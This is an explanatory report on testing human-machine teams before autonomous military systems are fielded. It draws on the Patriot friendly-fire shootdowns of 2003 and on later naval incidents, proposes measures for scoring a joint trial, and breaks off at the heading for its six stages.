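# Testing human-machine teaming before deploying autonomous systems alongside human forces

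## What is a human-machine team, and why test it as a team?

A human-machine team consists of people and one or more automated systems that share a task and depend on each other to complete it. Armed forces now form such teams with drones, ground vehicles, vessels and air defences. An infantry company may advance behind a robotic vehicle that searches for mines, or a pilot may lead a formation that includes uncrewed aircraft. People still command these teams, but software now determines some things that soldiers used to decide, such as which route to take or when to fire, and nearby soldiers have to plan around the result.

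A human-machine team differs from a person with a tool in that the human and the machine depend on each other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US researchers, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map. The soldier and the equipment are not a team, because none of these items has a role of its own in the task. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) contrasts artillery with an uncrewed aircraft that classifies targets by itself. A gunner knows what the gun can do and, barring malfunction or miscalculation, can predict the result. The aircraft gives its operator information that changes the next order, which in turn changes what the aircraft does. The paper defines teaming by this feedback loop, in which human and machine alter each other's behaviour.

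Some researchers, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object to the word "teammate". Shneiderman argues that it raises hopes designers cannot meet, and he prefers terms like "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves a person's goals. The National Academies committee discussed his objection but kept "team", noting that militaries have long worked with animals and that being on a team does not imply equal ability or authority. It also conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates. The choice of word makes little difference to testing, because a machine that picks its own path through a platoon creates the same need for coordination whatever its users call it.

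### Levels of human control

Under remote control, a person steers the machine the whole time from somewhere else. For example, a soldier behind a wall drives a bomb-disposal robot with a joystick. The robot does almost nothing the soldier did not order, so it is still close to a tool.

A semi-autonomous weapon performs more tasks itself, but a person picks the target. The main US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), restricts such a weapon to individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and rank candidates and steer itself to impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups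 on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight paths even after losing the radio link.

Under supervisory control, also called "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way. An Altius can carry out the entire mission, and the operator intervenes only if something goes wrong.

With full autonomy, nobody supervises the machine after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. The V2U may too. It is a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target) that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In US usage, an "autonomous weapon system" is any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so the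 term covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

The same hardware can be used at different levels. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each Altius attack, so units were using a drone built for supervisory control as a semi-autonomous one. A system may also change level mid-mission. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls for testers to examine each level, the transitions between levels, and cases where a person should intervene but does not. Test planners who rely only on a system's official category will also miss how limited supervision can be in practice. In missile defence, for example, the operator may have so little time that he either cannot respond or simply trusts the machine.

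### Tests, trials and fielding

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification, and its developers or programme office usually run it. They might measure how far away a sensor can detect a truck, or whether a radio link survives jamming. An operational test checks whether ordinary troops, rather than an expert crew from the manufacturer, can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, ARLIS's report of a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, quotes US law, which defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to judge whether equipment suits "typical military users".

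Fielding means issuing a system to units for operational use. The Department of Defense directive distinguishes fielding from testing, exercises and experiments, regardless of how the military bought the system. Prototypes that a unit takes into combat have been fielded, even if the contract describes the purchase as a demonstration.

A staged joint trial is a series of increasingly realistic trials in which the system works with human-commanded units and must pass each stage before moving to the next. "Joint" here means people and machines together, not several armed services as in ordinary military usage. The series overlaps both kinds of test. Its early stages can take place while engineers can still change the design cheaply. Its late stages can include a force-on-force trial, in which the team faces a live opposing force that chooses its own actions, and weapons effects are simulated.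 If the system passes, it is then fielded.

Current practice is less tidy than that order. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends replacing the old sequence of separate test phases with a continuum that begins in early research and continues after fielding, because the software in autonomous systems keeps changing. A joint trial before fielding would then be a required step in a longer process, and a large software update could mean repeating it.

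Testers in a joint trial watch for problems such as friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, which official reports also call fratricide. The safeguard against it is combat identification, the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. People and machines use many clues, including the object's appearance, position and movement, and what headquarters knows about where friendly units are. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment provides one clue. It sends a coded question and treats a correct coded reply as proof of a friend. The lack of a valid reply proves much less, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can't give one, and neither can a civilian without the equipment.

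### Why two separate passes are not a pass for the team

In a hypothetical attack, a platoon of thirty soldiers has orders to capture a trench that holds a machine gun. A small armed drone supports them, and the company commander has selected the gun as the drone's target. In developmental tests, the drone hit 49 of 50 targets and never struck a friendly marker. The platoon has just passed its own assessment, an assault with support from a crewed helicopter.

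The drone broadcasts a warning thirty seconds before it strikes, then strikes even if troops are near the target. Its designers assumed that troops who heard the warning would halt. Nobody was ever near the target on the test range, so this assumption was never tested. The platoon is used to working with helicopter pilots, who break off when they see their own soldiers close to the target. The platoon leader hears the warning and keeps going, because stopping in the open under machine-gun fire gets people killed. The bomb lands exactly on the gun as the first four soldiers reach it.

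Neither side did anything wrong by its own standard, since the drone hit the right target and the platoon arrived on time. The attack would have worked if only one of them had given way, but if both had, the gun would have kept firing at soldiers lying in the open. Whether the drone's rule is safe depends on the platoon's rule, so testing the drone alone can't show that it is safe. Two human crews might find the mismatch by talking after an exercise. Current autonomous systems can't take part in that kind of conversation, which the Department of Defense guidebook lists as one reason teaming is hard to test.

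Better rules would fix this example. They would not fix the way people change once they have worked with a machine for a while. Suppose that a machine labels a friendly vehicle as hostile in 1 case out of 100, and that an operator, tested separately, overlooks such a mistake 5 times out of 100. Multiplying the two gives a team error in 1 case out of 2,000. But the correct sum is:

P(team error) = P(machine wrong) × P(operator misses it, given that the machine is wrong)

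The separate test did not measure the last term. An operator who has seen the machine get two hundred labels right may approve the next one without looking. The miss rate then approaches 100 per cent, and the team errs in about 1 case out of 100, twenty times as often as the separate results suggested. Those results are still accurate, but the operator's trust calibration has worsened. Trust calibration is how closely an operator's reliance on a machine matches the machine's actual reliability in that situation. It can also worsen in the other direction, when an operator overrules a machine that is right.

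An average can also hide when a machine most needs help. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a machine that is 90 per cent accurate overall but fails every time visibility is poor. If the people backing it up also see worst in fog, they will fail at the same time as the machine.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, test this general point by simulating a journey through a minefield. An uncrewed aircraft scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, a human or an AI picks the route, and a ground vehicle drives on. The AI is faster than the human, but its performance varies a lot with terrain, while the human's is steadier. They varied how the human and the AI shared the work. In some arrangements the human had to approve the AI's classification, in others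 the AI could override the human's, and in others one could hand over a decision to the other. They then compared travel times, mines hit and classification errors with those of a human alone and an AI alone.

Some mixed teams performed outside the range between the human-only and AI-only teams. Changing only how the human fitted into the team changed the results significantly, even though the AI's technical performance was held constant. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

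The humans in this experiment were simulated. In one arrangement, the "human" demands less confidence from the AI after each correct call and 20 per cent more after an encounter with a mine. The experiment therefore shows that a team's results can differ from those of its components, but it does not measure how large the difference would be with real soldiers. The National Academies committee also holds that a team's performance does not break down into individual performances, and CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, warns that technical measures may not reflect operational performance.

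Component tests are still useful. A drone that cannot find the machine gun will fail with any platoon, and it is cheaper to learn that before testing them together. Testing the team matters less when people and machines hardly interact, as when a Harpy flies against radars far from any friendly unit. It matters more when the machine works with several people at once, when timing is tight, or when it encounters soldiers who have never trained with it. The Department of Defense guidebook lists all three as conditions that make teaming harder.

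### The question in dispute

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the human-machine team. They must also assess how well users can predict the system's actions and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react.

Those who want trials first can point to the platoon in the trench. On a range with simulated weapons, the clash between the two rules would have meant only a lost afternoon. Those who want to deploy first reply that the enemy and the software both change quickly, so a system may be out of date by the time it passes a long trial, and troops meanwhile go without equipment that could have protected them. As a compromise, an army might require joint trials for armed systems that work close to its own soldiers and let units learn to work with unarmed scouting systems on the job.

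The Pentagon has recently moved towards giving evidence from combat a larger role. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers a letter of 19 October 2026 about Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," its two signatories wrote. They also promised that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper, which supporters of joint trials could endorse. The letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

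The dispute is over whether an autonomous system must pass staged trials with the units it will fight beside before going to war, or whether some or all of that learning can happen after fielding.

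## Would joint trials have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can fire by itself while its crew supervises. The Army had fielded it in 1984 and tested it repeatedly. Tests and exercises had exposed some of the faults behind the shootdowns, but the Army went to war without fixing them. Other faults stayed hidden because nobody had tested whether crews could catch the system's mistakes. A joint trial could probably have exposed much of what went wrong, but it would have prevented the deaths only if someone had acted on the results.

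### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van where two operators watch the radar picture. The computer follows each object the radar detects, called a "track", and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with an engagement but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, it fires unless an operator stops it. In his history *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, describes automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, because crews had few chances to influence the computer's decisions once they had switched it on.

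Engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight off a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

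In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to work through each step of an engagement. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was nevertheless pleased with Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode, while cutting training and assigning less experienced people to its crews.

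The Army's confidence rested partly on inflated figures. It first reported that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they targeted, according to *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (Los Angeles Times, April 2003). It later reduced the claim to 24 warheads destroyed, and the leader of a congressional study said that the best evidence supported between zero and four. This weakens the case for using combat results in place of trials, because the Army based twelve years of policy on a combat record it had misread.

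### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began his descent, a nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence, so the crew launched a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

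The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been tailored to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

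The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. The navigator later checked that the switches were in the right position. But certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, and the board found no firm evidence that the equipment had responded to any query during the flight. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they had known that their IFF had failed.

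Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1. The battery had not loaded these codes, and the board believed that poor communications might have made them harder to obtain. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

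Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute and added that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley, in a 2007 report, put it at less than ten seconds. On either account, the crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as they had been trained to do. They had practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms.

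As in the imaginary attack on the trench, both sides followed their own procedures. The Tornado flew at the published speed and height for its return, and the Patriot crew complied with the rules on self-defence. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), analyses the loss using a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as broken parts. One of the requirements he derives is that operators must have another way to identify an aircraft when the primary one fails, which this crew lacked.

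### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before a battery could fire. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select targets to engage, but no missile would launch until a crew returned a launcher to ready.

About a week and a half later, the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, overseeing the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

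According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified the track as one, so the first launcher to become ready fired without any further action by the crew. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find a Navy F/A-18 in the area. The missile hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, the third man to die in the shootdowns.

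An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. In his view, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what the order would do. The safeguard was dangerous because it made a routine order to prepare equivalent to an order to fire. A crew could have discovered this in an afternoon with simulated launchers, but the commanders had devised the arrangement in the middle of a war.

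The Air Force then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. It rated the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and one probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

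Its summary's count of three friendly-fire incidents includes one in which a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. On 24 March, the battery's radar locked onto an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the battery but injured no one. A former Pentagon testing chief told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

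The board identified three shortfalls:

- **Combat identification.** Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly".
- **Shared awareness.** Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships (ships with an automated air-defence system) could not reliably exchange and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with battalion headquarters as its closest connection, and even that link was sometimes weak.
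- **Operating philosophy.** The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it suited Iraq badly.

In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engagement. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot fire units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even very rare errors become likely. US units fired on eleven targets in all, two of them friendly.

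To prevent a repeat, the board called for a fix to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over the battery's major actions. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of failure, so any conclusion about what a joint trial would have changed is also somewhat uncertain.

### What tests and exercises had already exposed

The failure of Mode 4 did not surprise the Defense Science Board, because many training exercises had already shown the same problem. No further trial was needed to discover it, and the board said it was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support.

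Testers also knew from a series of operational tests that Patriot's computer could misclassify tracks, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its soldiers. Developers did not fully fix the weakness in later software, and the information did not reach operator training or written procedures. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

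Hawley had given his own warning in 1992. After reading the research on how people supervise automated systems, he concluded that the Army would have trouble with automatic mode. He argued this to the people developing the system and its training, and wrote a paper to support his case, without success. After the war, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the inquiry then told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

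Hawley is the main source for both the warning and the test results, and he has a stake in having been right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic protocol and the training that taught crews to trust it, and the Army's inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley's claim is also fairly modest, since he writes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make with an automated system but are very weak at predicting when or how often.

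The test record was less explicit about the crews. Hawley reviewed human-factors assessments from the mid-1980s onwards and found that they dealt largely with displays, controls and users' opinions, and didn't discuss whether operators could supervise a system that now did most of the work. Problems with human performance had begun to appear in test results, but people usually dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

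### What nobody had tested

The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known mistakes in classifying tracks. According to Hawley, it never tested this assumption. The Army therefore had no measured value for the operator's miss rate in the formula for team error.

The PAC-3 version of Patriot had, however, completed its initial operational test before it deployed, according to the *Annual Report FY 2003* of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In that test, PAC-3 failed to demonstrate "ripple fire", the launch of missiles in quick succession, which was the standard method against ballistic missiles. It then used ripple fire successfully against two missiles during the war in Iraq.

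The Los Angeles Times reports that four operational tests involved seven PAC-3 missiles, of which two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. These results are some evidence of whether Patriot could hit what it aimed at, but even a perfect score would not have shown whether it would aim at a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

The published findings on the Tornado shootdown do not mention any earlier trial of a battery in the same condition as the one in Kuwait, which had no communications suite and no Mode 1 codes while coalition aircraft were returning overhead. A trial could easily reproduce each of these conditions, but anticipating the combination is harder, and a planner in 2002 might reasonably have assumed that a battery would deploy with its radios.

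### Would a staged trial have been enough?

A trial could have done more about some of the faults than others. The table assumes a joint trial before the war, with friendly aircraft taking part and organisers who could hold back the system or restrict its use. The last column is a judgement, because we can't test what would have happened.

| Fault | Position before the war | Likely effect of a joint trial |
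|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF often failed | Exercises had shown it many times | Little to discover, but it could have forced a repair |
| The computer misclassified tracks | Operational tests had shown it | Could have forced narrower criteria or tighter firing rules |
| Crews trusted wrong classifications | Nobody had tested whether crews would catch them | Good chance of exposing it, if some friendly aircraft flew without IFF |
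| The battery lacked communications and Mode 1 codes | The problem arose during deployment | Would have helped only if planners had included degraded communications |
| Interference produced a false missile track | The published accounts do not say whether anyone knew of the risk | Uncertain; it would depend on recreating the interference |
| An order to get ready caused automatic firing | Commanders introduced standby after the first shootdown | Out of reach before the war, though crews could have rehearsed it in the field |

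The Tornado shootdown is the stronger case for trials, because the overly broad criteria, the reliance on an IFF reply and the crews' habit of trusting the display all existed before the invasion. Testers could have recreated the accident by having a friendly aircraft with its IFF switched off descend towards a battery whose crew had not been told to expect it. If several crews had fired, it would have been hard to keep claiming that operators could compensate for the system's errors.

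Banning automatic mode might not have saved the Tornado. In the British account, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile themselves. They had little information beyond what the computer displayed, so a rule requiring human approval would not have provided an independent check. Better criteria, an independent source of information and practice with false alarms would all have helped more.

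It is harder to say whether a joint trial would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. A trial might have taught crews more about what automatic mode would do, and a tactical director with that experience might have phrased the order differently. But the particular hazard arose only after the Tornado was lost, and a trial passed before the war would have covered a way of operating that the Army had abandoned by the time the F/A-18 was shot down.

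#### The post-war test

A later test gives the best evidence on whether detecting the problems would have led the Army to fix them. After the war, the Army developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, partly to correct the faults that contributed to the shootdowns. It also tried having a larger command team take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. A unit trained for the test from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test.

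This was close to a joint trial, and the deaths of 2003 gave everyone involved a reason to take it seriously. Yet simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the existing standard provided.

Hawley's team then came under what he calls enormous pressure to support a conditional release, with a promise that fixes would follow. The request for release mostly ignored the human performance problems, which Army procedure made easier to ignore than hardware or software faults. When a test reveals such a fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator judged that it had no such authority over the commands responsible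 for training. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply.

The unit in this test had completed its training events without reaching the required level of skill, and test planners rewrote parts of the script to work around this. When poorly prepared crews make mistakes, it is hard to tell whether the system or the training is to blame, and an easier script can hide the mistakes. A requirement that joint trials merely take place could produce many more tests like this one.

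By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army had accepted that the system was not always right and had added oversight to firing decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question a classification. Yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient.

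#### The cost of holding Patriot back

If a trial had blocked Patriot's deployment until every fault was fixed, more people could have died than the three killed in the shootdowns. Coalition forces would have faced nine ballistic missiles with less protection, and commanders feared chemical warheads.

Restricting Patriot's use would have been a more sensible response to a failed trial. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. No Iraqi aircraft were flying, so the coalition had little to lose by making it harder to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. The restrictions could also have included safe corridors.

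Such rules would still have involved a trade-off, because anti-radiation missiles endanger radar crews and a crew that waits to be certain may wait too long. The clampdown after the second shootdown also showed how easily a restriction can go too far. Trials could have measured how much time crews gained or lost under different rules before commanders had to choose between them under fire.

### Has the pattern recurred?

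Air defences have fired on friendly aircraft several times since 2003, but only some of those cases resemble the Patriot shootdowns. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the US war with Iran. All six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the Journal's sources said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired all three missiles. If they are right, the incident provides little evidence about automated air defence.

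The latest loss also appears to involve one aircraft firing on another. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 and was soon safe. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. The investigation continues, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. These two cases are a reminder that aircrews also shoot at their own side. They do not show whether automation makes the problem better or worse, because nobody publishes how many times crews correctly held their fire.

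The case of the German frigate *Hessen* is a closer match. In late February 2024, soon after reaching the Red Sea, it fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone was flying without a transponder signal to identify it as friendly. The Germans had asked nearby allies about the drone before they fired, a second means of identification that the Patriot crew in Kuwait had lacked, but this failed too. The *Hessen* belonged to a European Union mission, while the United States led a separate one in the same waters. A trial of the ship or the German navy alone would not have tested the connection between the two missions.

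#### The USS Gettysburg

The most thoroughly documented recent case involves the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. On 22 December 2024, local time, it fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking the carrier's strike group.

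Much of the Navy's investigation resembles the reports on Patriot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. People aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was faulty. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

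The captain, not the machine, decided to fire. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team did not help him regain it. As with the Tornado, a human decision gave little protection when the people making it were wrong about what was happening.

The investigation covers joint training more directly than anything published about Patriot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group as one of the factors in the shootdown. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had also missed the planning for that day's attack on the Houthis. An exercise to get the ships working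 together had lasted two days. One member of the group told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

More practice together would probably have helped, but the ship had already been through training and certification. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but failed to back one another up as they had been "trained on, and certified" to do. This is uncomfortable for supporters of joint trials, because certification is similar to passing a trial, and it did not guarantee that the crew would perform the same way months into a deployment, with faulty equipment and alongside people they had hardly worked with.

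After the shootdown, the Navy found that the problem between IFF and the Aegis combat system affected other warships too, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Joint trials might have uncovered the software fault earlier, and one trial could have served every ship that used the same software. But the cruiser and the carrier's air wing were also unfamiliar with each other, and only practising together could have fixed that. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the strike group's equipment and proficiency.

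## How is a staged joint trial built and scored?

The US Army's post-war Patriot test was hard to interpret because planners had rewritten parts of the script to suit unready crews. A joint trial is useful only if its organisers decide beforehand what would count as failure and keep to that decision even when it is inconvenient.

### Test or demonstration?

A demonstration shows that a system can do something, while a test also looks for the conditions in which it fails. Visitors may struggle to tell them apart, because in both the soldiers advance, the robot drives forward and the target falls. They can ask whether anyone wrote down the pass mark before the first run, whether the system had a real chance of failing, and who scored the runs.

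Organisers who choose the pass mark after the trial can pick one that the system has already met. They can also make failure almost impossible, for example by letting the manufacturer's engineer restart a frozen robot and counting the run as a success. Independent scoring matters because the manufacturer and the programme office both need good results to keep their funding. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing addresses part of this problem by requiring testers to keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used to train the AI model. Organisers of a field trial can similarly keep the next scenario secret from both the manufacturer and the platoon.

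Demonstrations can win support for a promising idea, but they tend to leave out the difficult connections between systems. In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) discuss several US projects, including one on autonomous dogfighting. The group, which includes defence-industry engineers and an Air Force test commander, concludes that these projects had shown leaders what AI could do, but that nobody had yet looked closely at how the technology would fit into military networks or work with other companies' equipment.

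Early experiments do not need a pass mark either. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) found no theory that designers could use to decide how to divide work between people and autonomous machines. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, their paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (a US non-profit that advises the government), therefore recommends early experiments with actual operators or close substitutes. Such experiments mislead only if someone later presents them as a test that the system passed.

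### What testers measure

Mission success alone may not reveal that a team works badly. A soldier might catch every mistake a robot makes during a slow exercise, then miss them in a faster fight. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, also from the Institute for Defense Analyses, point out that a team can complete its mission even when the human or the machine performs poorly. They recommend measuring the capabilities the team brings to the mission, how its members interact during it, and what they achieve.

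A joint trial could cover these with five measures:

| Measure | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success against a human-only baseline | Share of runs in which the team reaches its objective within set limits on time and casualties, minus the share for a comparable unit without the machine | Percentage points |
| Wrong engagements | Attacks on friendly troops, civilians or anything else the rules of engagement protect | Number per 100 engagements, and number per run |
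| Time to notice and stop a machine error | Time from the start of the error until the machine has actually stopped | Seconds |
| Workload | How hard the operator has to work, according to a questionnaire and a second task such as answering radio calls | Score from 0 to 100, and percentage of calls missed |
| Trust calibration | How often the operator accepts the machine's wrong outputs, and how often the operator rejects its correct ones | Two percentages |

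Wrong engagements need to be reported both as a total count and as a rate per 100 engagements. If a platoon with robots fires twice as often as one without them, it could hit friendly forces twice as often even though its error rate per 100 engagements is the same.

The time to stop an error has three parts:

T(stop) = time to notice + time to give the command + time for the machine to halt

The total stopping time has to be shorter than the time the machine takes to do harm. Suppose a robot fires eight seconds after it locks onto a target. If the median stopping time is six seconds but one attempt in five takes longer than eight, one mistaken lock in five still ends in a shot. Testers should therefore report the slowest attempts as well as the typical one.

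Trust calibration is also easy to misread. Suppose a machine labels 200 objects and gets 20 wrong. Its operator accepts 179 of the labels, or 89.5 per cent, which almost matches the machine's 90 per cent accuracy. But if 8 of the accepted labels were wrong, the operator accepted 40 per cent of the machine's errors and rejected 9 of its 180 correct labels. The overall acceptance rate makes the operator's trust look well calibrated because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. To measure them separately, testers have to know the right answer for every object, which usually means planting the errors themselves.

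The Department of Defense manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, but human-factors specialists usually mean the strain on the operator. A low strain score is not always good, since a bored supervisor may stop paying attention.

The best mix of measures depends on how much control a person has over the system. If a person must approve each target, the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends focusing on whether the display helps that person make an informed decision. For a system under supervisory control, testers should examine whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts its supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. For an unsupervised system, the main concern is whether it stays within the commander's intent.

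According to the guidebook, the department's models and measures of teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", and they assume that people behave fairly predictably, which may not be true under stress. Even so, testing the machine alone would be a poor substitute. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which improving an AI's standalone accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

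### The six stages

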